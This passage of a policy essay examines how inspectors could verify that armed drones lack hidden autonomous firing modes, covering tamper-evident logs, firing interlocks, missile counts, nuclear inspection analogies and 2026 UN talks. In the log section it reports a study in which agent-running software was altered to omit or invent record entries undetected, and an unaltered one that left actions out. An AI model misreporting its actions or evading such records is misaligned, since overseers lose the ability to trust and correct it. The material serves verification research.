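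Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that no cryptographic method can stop an attacker who has taken over the machine from making it write whatever they want from then on. As with attestation, the protection also depends on who holds the key. A defence ministry that holds A₀ can expose changes by a rogue unit or an enemy, but it can also rewrite the log, so a neighbouring state would want a treaty body to hold A₀. Even then, the log would not protect against an owner who built the drone to write false entries, because that owner would have controlled it since before the first entry.

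### Gubrud and Altmann's scheme

The most detailed proposal for weapons comes from Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for a group of scientists who campaign for limits on military robots. It assumes a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely operated ones. Since inspectors cannot realistically check software for an autonomous option, they would check whether a human controlled each use of force, as Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, explains. With the details that Altmann added in 2024, the scheme has these steps:

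1. The control station records what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands and the console, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the responsible commander. The recording runs from just before the selection of the target until shortly after the command to engage.
2. The state keeps this recording in a "black box". A black box on the drone records the launch in parallel.
3. A "glass box" at the console, whose hardware and software are public, stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command. Together these form a "use of force identifier".
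4. Immediately after the engagement, the console sends the identifier to another glass box on the drone. That box also stores the time of the launch and a hash of the drone's own data.
5. Inspectors from a treaty body visit periodically, check the glass boxes and copy what they contain. The state could also transfer the identifiers through a secure server.
6. Months later, the treaty body asks for the full recordings of some engagements, which it picks at random or because something looked suspicious. It hashes what the state hands over and compares the results with the stored hashes.

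The recorded command must come before the recorded launch. If the console recorded a command at 14:03:10.0 and the drone recorded a launch at 14:03:10.6, the command could have caused the launch. If the drone recorded the launch at 14:03:09.8, something else caused it, or the clocks disagree. A command takes at least a quarter of a second to arrive by satellite, so a drone clock that is half a second behind could make a commanded launch appear to precede its command. The correct order is only weak evidence of human control, because software that had already chosen the target could wait for an operator's command before firing.

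A drone that dives into its target destroys its glass box. Altmann proposes that such a drone send its data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute and store both hashes. This preserves the evidence but gives up the independent record on the weapon. If a hidden mode stops the drone from transmitting before it dives, the station receives no data to hash.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares logs that operators write themselves to a crew's logbook. People trust an aircraft's flight recorder more because someone other than the crew builds it, seals it and controls who opens it. Gubrud and Altmann's black boxes are like the logbook, and their glass boxes are meant to be closer to flight recorders, but the owner has the glass boxes nearly all the time. Nuclear inspectors have faced the same difficulty. According to *Differential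 fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), inspectors under New START, the treaty then limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, mainly checked that their neutron detectors responded to a test source, and did little to test the detectors' software for tampering.

The scheme still seems to have no public prototype. In 2024 Altmann listed the glass boxes, simulations, rules for self-destroying weapons and a systematic study of cheating as work still to do. *Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof black box for a drone that attacks on its own, but only as a "vision".

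Engineers have built and measured similar recorders for AI agents, which are programs that carry out computer tasks on their own. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports on one that adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. In the paper's tests, it detected every edited, deleted or reordered entry without a false alarm. The paper excludes completeness from its goals because the recorder cannot guarantee that every event reaches it.

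### A shot that never reaches the log

Suppose the drone records "armed", launches a missile through a hidden wire, and then records "disarmed". Every entry is true and every link is correct, but the record omits the launch. In the toy chain the links are 11 and 89, the same as if the drone had armed, done nothing and disarmed.

Zhao proves a general version of this point. Two possible histories can have the same log. In one, every shot was authorised. In the other, there was also an unauthorised shot, which the owner left out of the log. Any method that reads only the log must give the same answer for both, so it can never reliably confirm that every shot was authorised. Signatures and outside copies of the links don't help, because the missing shot changes none of them. Disproving the owner's claim is easier, because it takes only one independently recorded shot with no match in a complete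 list of authorisations.

A valid hash chain gives little assurance if the program writing the record is dishonest. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, altered a program that runs AI agents so that it omitted or invented entries in its own record. The hash chain was valid in all 28 runs. In a separate test, the AI model that was best at telling altered records from genuine ones caught only about half of the altered ones. Comparing records with a second log, kept by a separate program outside the first program's control, exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. The comparison also showed that a widely used, unaltered program had left actions out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. These detection and omission rates come from software tasks and are a poor guide to rates in weapons, but weapons also need a second, independent program to keep a record.

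The glass box on the drone in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme could write the engagement record. Under their proposal, it could detect a launch with its own sensor, from a signal sent by the weapon, or both. The weapon's signal can't be relied on to reveal a launch through a hidden channel, because the weapon's software can withhold it. The glass box therefore needs its own sensor, such as a switch on the launch rail that opens when the missile leaves. Inspectors would then have to confirm that the missile cannot leave without opening the switch.

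### No entry, no firing power

Designers can also make the log entry a condition for firing:

1. The checkpoint approves a command and sends a log entry to the recorder.
2. The recorder stores the entry, reads it back from memory to make sure it is there, and returns a signed receipt.
3. The interlock connects firing power only after it has verified the receipt, and accepts each receipt once.

In the notation of the launch rule, with "stored" meaning that the recorder has stored a new engagement entry, the requirement is:

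G ( launch → Y ( ¬launch S stored ) )

The drone must store an entry before each missile launch, with no other launch in between, so one entry cannot cover two shots.

If the power fails after the recorder stores the entry but before the missile leaves, the log shows a shot that was never fired. A later "missile away" entry would distinguish real launches from failed ones. The more serious drawback is that a broken recorder disarms the drone. A spare recorder reduces this risk, but commanders would still be adding a part whose failure could leave a crew undefended.

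Storing the entry on board takes very little time. Waiting for the control station to confirm a copy would protect the entry even if the enemy shot the drone down a second later, but it would delay each shot by another trip to the satellite and back, and an enemy could prevent every shot by jamming the link. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) describes a compromise that public logs of website certificates use. The log issues a signed promise to include a certificate within a fixed time. A drone could likewise store its entries on board and be required to upload them within, say, 24 hours of landing. Numbering the entries consecutively would reveal any that went missing on the way. If the drone also wrote an entry every minute, even when nothing happened, a 20-hour flight would produce 1,200 of them, and nobody could switch off the recorder for long without leaving a gap.

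This design removes unlogged firing channels only if all firing power passes through the interlock. The fifth premise therefore depends on the first, because a second wire to the missile's motor would bypass both the interlock and the recorder.

### Counting the missiles

A missile fired through a hidden channel is still missing from the stock, even if the engagement log omits it. An inspector can check for this by comparing the log with the records of the munitions depot, which someone else keeps. Suppose the depot issued 40 missiles to a drone unit in a month. If the log shows that the unit fired 37, and the unit returned 2, then 40 − 37 − 2 = 1 missile is unexplained.

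It may have left through an unlogged channel, but there are many innocent explanations:

- A clerk counted 40 missiles when there were 39.
- The missile fell off in flight, or a crew jettisoned it before an emergency landing.
- It was on a drone that crashed or that the enemy shot down.
- It is still under the wing of a drone that landed at another airfield.
- The unit lent it to another unit, and nobody did the paperwork.
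- A disposal team destroyed it because it was damaged.
- The drone fired it on a proper order, but the recorder failed.

Zhao describes a similar case, in which a company's mail server shows four messages from an AI agent's account but the agent's signed log contains only three. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao leaves the case undecided until another record, such as the identity of the program that connected to the server, shows which of these happened. For the missile, that record might be a crash report or the other airfield's stock list.

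Statistics help when a unit cannot account for several missiles. Suppose honest units lose track of one missile in 200. The chance that an honest unit with 40 missiles has lost track of at least one is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 per cent, so one missing missile means little. The chance of three or more is about 0.1 per cent, so that many would justify an investigation.

Inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as totals, because two errors can cancel out. If the log lists missile 22 twice and omits missile 17, it still shows the right number of shots. Inspectors should also check that every missile missing from the store has a logged shot and that every logged shot has a missing missile, since a logged shot without one suggests that someone invented an entry.

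The comparison fails if the owner also falsifies the depot's records, for example by issuing 41 missiles and writing down 40 to hide one shot. Inspectors would need a count from outside the armed force, such as a foreign manufacturer's delivery list, or seals on the store. The method also works less well for machine guns, which fire hundreds of rounds, and for cheap drones that are themselves the munition. Kallenborn reports that Russia and Ukraine have fielded more than a million drones and lose them in large numbers. If 1 per cent of a million drones were unaccounted for, that would be 10,000, far more than a government would need for a secret attack.

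### Whether a person decided

A complete log would show that the weapon fired and that it received an authorisation. Gubrud and Altmann also want it to show that a person made the decision, but they admit that this "is difficult" to prove.

They suggest storing identity codes in physical keys that the operator and commander must carry and that the weapon needs in order to work. If the operator leaves the key in the console, software there may be able to use it without anyone pressing a button. A key with its own button and small screen would be better, because it could show the target and produce a signature for that attack only. Bindschaedler and colleagues also recommend that an approval carry a signature tied to the specific action. The signature still shows only that a person, or a device built for the purpose, pressed the key's button.

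People usually need at least 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, so a command sent 0.05 seconds after the target appears almost certainly came from software. A slow reaction is not evidence of a human, because software can wait ten seconds before it sends a command. Altmann also considers it a warning sign if a swarm splits into more independent groups than the available operators could control.

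The video of the operator's hands is harder to fake than a log entry, but the stored hash shows only that the footage has not changed since the glass box hashed it, so a state could prepare the footage beforehand. To prevent this, the glass box could display a new random number on the console a moment before each engagement, and the video would have to show it. This would not expose an operator who presses a disconnected button during the engagement when software gives the cue.

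A real operator may also exercise no judgement. Someone who approves 200 attacks in an hour has 18 seconds for each, and probably accepts whatever the machine suggests. Zhao warns that asking people to approve every action separately may encourage this habit, and notes that inspectors can still check an approval that covers a defined batch. For weapons, though, batches bring back the problem of authorisations so broad that nobody has looked at the individual targets. Gubrud and Altmann insist on a human decision for each use of force. They want the operator to perform one deliberate act to select the target if there is any ambiguity, and another to attack. They would also require the commander to have enough information to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise.

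A record can help to test that last requirement. If the stored video shows a blurred shape and a label reading "truck", a reviewer can conclude that nobody could have made a proper decision from it. But the reviewer can't tell from a clear picture whether the operator thought about it.

### Storage, secrecy and lost links

Altmann answers objections about cost by noting that armed forces already routinely record remotely controlled attacks. The records would also need little storage. Two video streams at 5 megabits per second for three minutes take up 225 megabytes, so one large disk could hold 1,000 engagements. The hashes and times for all 1,000 would fit in about 40 kilobytes.

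Secrecy is a more serious concern. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state keeps the recordings, that the treaty body sees only hashes until much later, and that a thief would get only "strings of gibberish". This is true of the hashes, but each identifier also includes a readable time. A stolen list would therefore show when and how often each unit fired, which is useful information for an enemy. The state could hash the time with a random number and reveal both later, but inspectors could not check the order of command and launch until then.

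A Dutch case shows the risk of relying on a state to keep its own records. In June 2015 the Dutch air force bombed an Islamic State car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. The military later said that it had overwritten a video recorded after the strike because the video showed nothing important. In March 2025, according to Just Security, the defence minister announced that the video had turned up at a military base, and it clearly showed the damage to the industrial area. NL Times reports that a commission of inquiry had already found the ministry's archives in disorder. The aircraft were crewed F-16s, but the same could happen with drone footage. If a treaty body had held a hash of the video, it would have known that the recording once existed. The hash could not have prevented the military from losing the video, so a treaty would also need a rule on what happens when a state cannot produce a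 recording.

The case also somewhat supports Altmann's view that states can release such material later. In the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Nota F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025), officials advised the minister that he could show footage once staff had removed the operational data, even though partner countries still flew the F-16. But in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme, removing anything from a recording changes its hash, so the treaty body could not confirm that the rest was genuine. To avoid this, the recorder would have to hash the pictures and the operational data separately from the start. Bindschaedler and colleagues have built something similar that uses a separate encryption key for each event, so an owner can disclose three events out of a thousand and keep the others secret.

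Altmann's scheme handles lost links less well. It relies on the identifier reaching the drone immediately after the engagement, as evidence that the drone and the console were in contact. If an enemy jams the radio just after an operator's command gets through, the drone's glass box will contain a launch but no identifier from the console, just as it would if the drone had attacked entirely on its own.

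## What outside inspectors could check, and what states accept

When a drone's record shows a launch with no matching command, somebody outside the unit has to decide whether an enemy jammed the radio or the drone attacked by itself. The argument for prevention by design has six premises, and the sixth is that whoever has to trust the weapon can check the other five. Four kinds of party might want to check them, and the table roughly estimates the access each could expect.

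| Who checks whom | Checkpoint code and keys | A weapon to take apart | Engagement records | Means of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A military checks its supplier | yes, if the contract says so | yes | already has them | withholding payment |
| A buyer checks an exporter | sometimes | yes, if the exporter permits it | already has them | buying elsewhere |
| A legislature or court checks its own forces | through experts with security clearance | unlikely | yes, unless the ministry refuses | the budget, or a judgment |
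| A treaty body checks a state | only what the treaty opens | a few, under escort | hashes, and some recordings later | public accusation |

### A military and its supplier

An armed force buying drones can require the supplier to hand over the source code, the tools that compile it and any formal proofs. It can also send its own engineers to the factory and keep several drones to dismantle. It could therefore test all five earlier premises for the checkpoint, the interlock and the recorder.

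The main obstacle is commercial. Suppliers earn money for decades from maintaining software that nobody else can read, so they charge heavily for the code or refuse to sell it. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, has repeatedly criticised the Pentagon for lacking technical data it needs to maintain its F-35 fighters. A military has the most bargaining power before it chooses a supplier, so it should demand access to the firing partition then. Even with that access, it could not rule out planted triggers in the recognition network.

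### A buyer and an exporter

Foreign buyers usually get less access. Britain, the largest foreign partner in the F-35 programme, pressed for the aircraft's source code, but in 2009 an American programme official said that no partner would receive it. In March 2025, after Washington briefly stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine, European commentators asked whether the United States could disable exported F-35s remotely. The Pentagon's programme office denied that the aircraft had a "kill switch", but buyers had little way to check this without the code.

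In one well-documented case, involving telephone networks, the buyer did get the code. In 2010 the Chinese company Huawei opened a centre in England where staff with British security clearance examined the equipment it sold to British operators. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported that it could give only limited assurance. After nine years of access to the source code, the centre still could not fully establish the fourth premise, that the fielded product matches the one inspectors checked. Huawei's build process did not reliably produce matching files, so the examiners could not confirm that the network was running the code they had read. One product contained 70 full copies of four versions of the same encryption library. British officials blamed poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

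Unlike a treaty inspector, a drone's buyer keeps the weapon, so it could build its own interlock and fit it on the wire to the missile. The interlock would pass a firing signal only when the buyer had authorised it. A trigger that the exporter had hidden in the mission computer could not then launch the missile on its own. The exporter would have to allow the modification, and the buyer would have to make sure that no other wire reaches the missile's motor.

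### A legislature or court and its own forces

Legislators can demand documents and hire experts, but they seldom handle a weapon. Their auditors can still learn a lot from the military's own tests. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office reviewed the Pentagon's test reports and found that testers had found serious cyber vulnerabilities in nearly every weapon system they examined that was still under development. A US law from December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report regularly to Congress on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These reports can cover only what the Pentagon knows about and chooses to include.

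Courts can also be denied evidence. In 1948 an American B-29 bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The Air Force refused to give the court its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the refusal without reading the report. The report, made public decades later, contained little about the secret equipment but described maintenance failures. A judge investigating an unexplained missile launch might meet the same refusal and have no way to know whether the government was protecting a military secret or hiding its own mistakes.

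### A treaty body and a state

A treaty body would be in the weakest position, because it could look only where the treaty allows. Even a strong right of access may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another member's territory, but no member did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Governments also fear that inspectors from a rival state will learn how to defeat their weapons. Nuclear negotiators have worked on this conflict between inspection and secrecy for decades.

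### Checking secret warheads

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could confirm that sealed containers held plutonium from weapons without learning its exact shape or composition. Detectors would take measurements behind an information barrier, which would show only whether the plutonium was of weapons grade and above an agreed mass. In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos used a component from a real weapon to show Russian visitors a related system that gave yes-or-no answers without revealing the measurements. The partners also drafted a model inspection agreement, but neither government put one into force.

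Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007 to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could take part in such checks. In an exercise in Norway in 2009, they swapped roles so that no British secret was at risk. The Norwegians played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, the British played the inspectors, and radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used seals and a jointly designed information barrier to follow the container through the process. A second exercise, in Britain in 2010, focused on how a host's security rules restrict inspectors. The exercises suggested that a host can admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive building and still protect its secrets. But a positive result from the information barrier meant only that the agreed material was present, so a host could get one with a fake warhead containing some of that material.

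A third method compares the object with a warhead that inspectors already accept as real, for example one that they have picked at random from a deployed missile. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, who later helped to build the inspection device with the 1970s processor, proposed a version with Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston in which the inspectors learn nothing except whether the two match. Such a scheme is called a zero-knowledge protocol. It works roughly like this:

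1. The host knows that, at one position behind the real warhead, a detector will count about 300 neutrons. It secretly preloads two detectors with 700 counts each.
2. The inspectors decide which detector goes behind the accepted warhead and which behind the object under test.
3. The host exposes both to the same neutron beam, and the inspectors read the totals.

If both objects are genuine, each total is about 1,000, and inspectors learn nothing about the 300 from it. If the tested object is a fake that lets 400 neutrons through, its total is about 1,100. Random variation in a count of 1,000 is about √1,000 ≈ 32, so the fake's total is above 1,000 by roughly three times the usual variation.

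The host could compensate by preloading the second detector with only 600. But if the inspectors put that detector behind the real warhead, the totals are 900 and 1,100, which reveals the fraud. If the inspectors choose at random each time, the host has a 1/2 chance of passing each round and a (1/2)⁵, or about 3 per cent, chance of passing five.

In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the principle on patterns of steel and aluminium cubes and could tell when a pattern had changed. There seems to be no public test on a real warhead.

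### Why a drone is a harder case than a warhead

These methods depend on physical properties that the host cannot change quickly. If a container holds four kilograms of plutonium on Monday and its seals are intact on Friday, it still holds four kilograms. But an owner can replace a drone's software without breaking a seal.

Nuclear inspectors can detect plutonium by its radiation whether or not anyone uses the bomb, but a hidden mode may have no measurable effect until its trigger occurs. After a state dismantles a warhead under supervision, nobody has to trust that warhead again, whereas a drone returns to service after inspection.

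The checkpoint is the closest match. Cryptographers have built zero-knowledge protocols that let a program's owner prove a statement about the program without showing it. A state might use one to prove that the checkpoint program with a particular hash obeys the launch rule. That would help with the third premise, but inspectors would still need to confirm that the drone runs the program with that hash. If the program were fixed in a sealed box with the interlock, the methods for following a sealed container would carry over fairly well.

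### Whether limits on autonomous weapons can be verified

The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, was the most pessimistic. In its final report in March 2021, it called arms control for AI-enabled weapons currently "technically unverifiable". It opposed a global ban, partly because it expected Russia and China to break their promises. It thought future binding limits would probably need effective verification, and it recommended that the Departments of Defense and Energy work on verification technology.

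Altmann nearly agrees with the commission about advance checks, but he thinks a ban is still possible because a treaty body could check the records of each attack afterwards. He admits that the "glass boxes" he proposes for this still need development and testing.

Mittelsteadt thinks inspections limited to the parts of a drone that can command force are worth developing. He expects states would keep their most secret technology out of any part they agreed to open to inspection, and seek their advantage elsewhere. States could make inspections easier by agreeing on standard labels for components and requiring clear comments in the code. He calls his report "a list of possibilities, not answers" and assumes that a state with enough determination and money could cheat. He thinks negotiations will fail if governments aren't motivated to bear the cost of redesigning their weapons. In reply to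 the objection about cost, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required changes that the United States was still working through more than twenty years later.

Mittelsteadt also argues that checks can discourage cheating even when they don't reliably catch it in time. If inspectors have a 30 per cent chance of finding a violation each year, and each year's result is independent, a government that keeps a hidden mode for five years has a 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83 per cent chance of being caught. However, repeated inspections add little if the government can restore the approved software before every visit.

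Kallenborn would move most of the verification effort to the battlefield. Arms control inspectors traditionally look for special materials and factories, but building an autonomous weapon takes only basic programming skills, and hobbyists have built autonomous paintball turrets at home. He wants investigators to establish whether a state has used a banned weapon, so that other states can punish it.

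### Evidence from the battlefield

Some of Kallenborn's evidence comes from watching attacks, where very fast reactions or large numbers of drones may indicate autonomy. If 300 drones attack different targets within a minute and 30 operators control them, each operator has six seconds per target. Kallenborn notes that drones following preset satellite coordinates could look much the same, so investigators should look for drones that change their behaviour when something unexpected happens.

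Captured drones provide better evidence. They may contain flight logs, images and video. Specialists such as Conflict Armament Research already trace the origin of parts from recovered weapons. Kallenborn says that a drone with no apparent way to receive commands was very probably autonomous. Investigators would need to check for an optical fibre link as well as a radio, since many drones in Ukraine receive commands through a thin fibre that they unwind behind them.

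Special AI chips are weaker evidence of autonomy, because a drone may use them to steer towards a target that a person has chosen. Mittelsteadt warns that an ordinary processor may be enough for autonomy in small drones. Kallenborn therefore seems too confident, at least about small drones, in regarding the absence of an AI chip as strong evidence against autonomy.

Intercepted orders, training manuals and military doctrine can also show whether an armed force planned to let its weapons attack on their own. Kallenborn admits that much of this depends on how open a government is, and that drone forensics is unlikely to solve the problem alone. Investigators often have reference data for commercial drones but not for military ones.

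Forensic investigators can search a captured drone for hidden modes without the owner's permission. If they found a working route from surveillance to an undeclared launch in even one drone, that would disprove the owner's declaration. Finding none would prove much less, because the owner may have altered only ten drones in a thousand. Investigators also normally get captured drones only after fighting has begun, which is too late to reassure a neighbour in peacetime.

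### What American and French rules require

Under the 2023 American directive on autonomy in weapons, a weapon can avoid senior review as semi-autonomous only if it has no mode in which it is designed to work autonomously. The directive also requires that a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact not start choosing targets by itself. The interface must show operators the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

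The directive defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. Under this definition, a shot from a secret mode is not an unintended engagement if the commander ordered it. The directive also requires weapons to keep each engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must stop or request further instructions.

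The directive requires designers to include safeguards against tampering that match the harm an intruder could cause. Its list of possible causes of failure includes enemy infiltration of the supply chain, so it covers a trigger that a foreign agent plants at a supplier. It also calls for auditable methods, data sources and design documents, but it does not require every engagement to leave a record. It gives no one outside the US government a right to inspect. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

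France bans lethal autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones, and says that a human must remain in the decision-making loop, according to AFP's *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* Rear Admiral Vincent Sebastien of the French defence ministry's AI agency told AFP that a commander's "appropriate control" varies with the system and the circumstances. The same drone could be banned or permitted depending on a setting, so outsiders would have difficulty checking compliance with this rule too.

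### The UN elements of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the convention's expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible instrument.

An earlier draft, the expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), shows what delegates had provisionally accepted by December 2025. Several of its measures resemble parts of prevention by design:

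- States should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can carry out autonomously.
- They should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during use.
- They should be able to deactivate it in time, or build in a way for it to destroy or disable itself.
- They should review any modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets.

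The draft addresses unintended engagements through understandable controls, written guidance and training. It would also require states to maintain effective internal procedures for investigating incidents that may have broken the law of war. It does not provide for outside inspections or an engagement log, and it does not prohibit undeclared modes. Its rule on mission parameters restricts changes a weapon makes to itself without human intervention, but it does not stop an owner from secretly changing the weapon, because the owner's action counts as human intervention.

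The adopted version is weaker. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that references to design and development, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, were dropped. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. These omissions matter here because a rule for prevention by design would have to cover design, and a rule requiring engagement records would be a form of traceability.

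States disagreed partly over wording. According to the United Nations' transcript of the debate, Australia said that some of the terms have separate technical meanings, and that a weapon needs to be only "adequately" predictable and explainable. The day before the text was adopted, the chair explained why he had removed a paragraph that, according to Austria, dealt with manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he says that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

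When the chair presented the result a week later, he listed a definition, the law of war, human judgement and control, ways to reduce risk, and accountability. Neither his summary nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions outside verification or hidden modes, so the adopted elements probably cover neither. The main additions that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) had recommended before the session concerned which targets autonomous weapons may attack, not verification or hidden modes.

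### Two more years

Many states wanted to turn the elements into a treaty. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly had adopted a resolution on these weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it (Human Rights Watch, 2025). By September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules. They included 70 of the convention's 128 parties, or about 55 per cent, but the convention works by consensus, so one party can block a decision.

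Russia objected at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It argued that existing law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that nobody had made a convincing case for further restrictions. It also claimed that these weapons can reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to decide how to keep humans in control. Austria replied, in effect, that another round of discussion would settle nothing and that the elements should become the basis for negotiations. China welcomed the report and said it supported developing rules by consensus. Türkiye had accepted the elements on the understanding that they created no new legal obligations, according to the United Nations' record of its statement.

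The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that it start negotiations, but the proposal failed. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, which cites the Swiss broadcaster RTS, the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report, attributes the resistance to leading developers of AI weapons wanting fewer restrictions.

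The conference instead gave the experts two years to "elaborate" an instrument. Anews reports that they may also recommend its legal force, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open". The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

Nakamitsu also regretted that procedural disputes had stopped the conference from reviewing how states carry out the convention's existing rules. The convention has no inspectors, so every party would have to agree to create a treaty body that could inspect a drone's firing partition.
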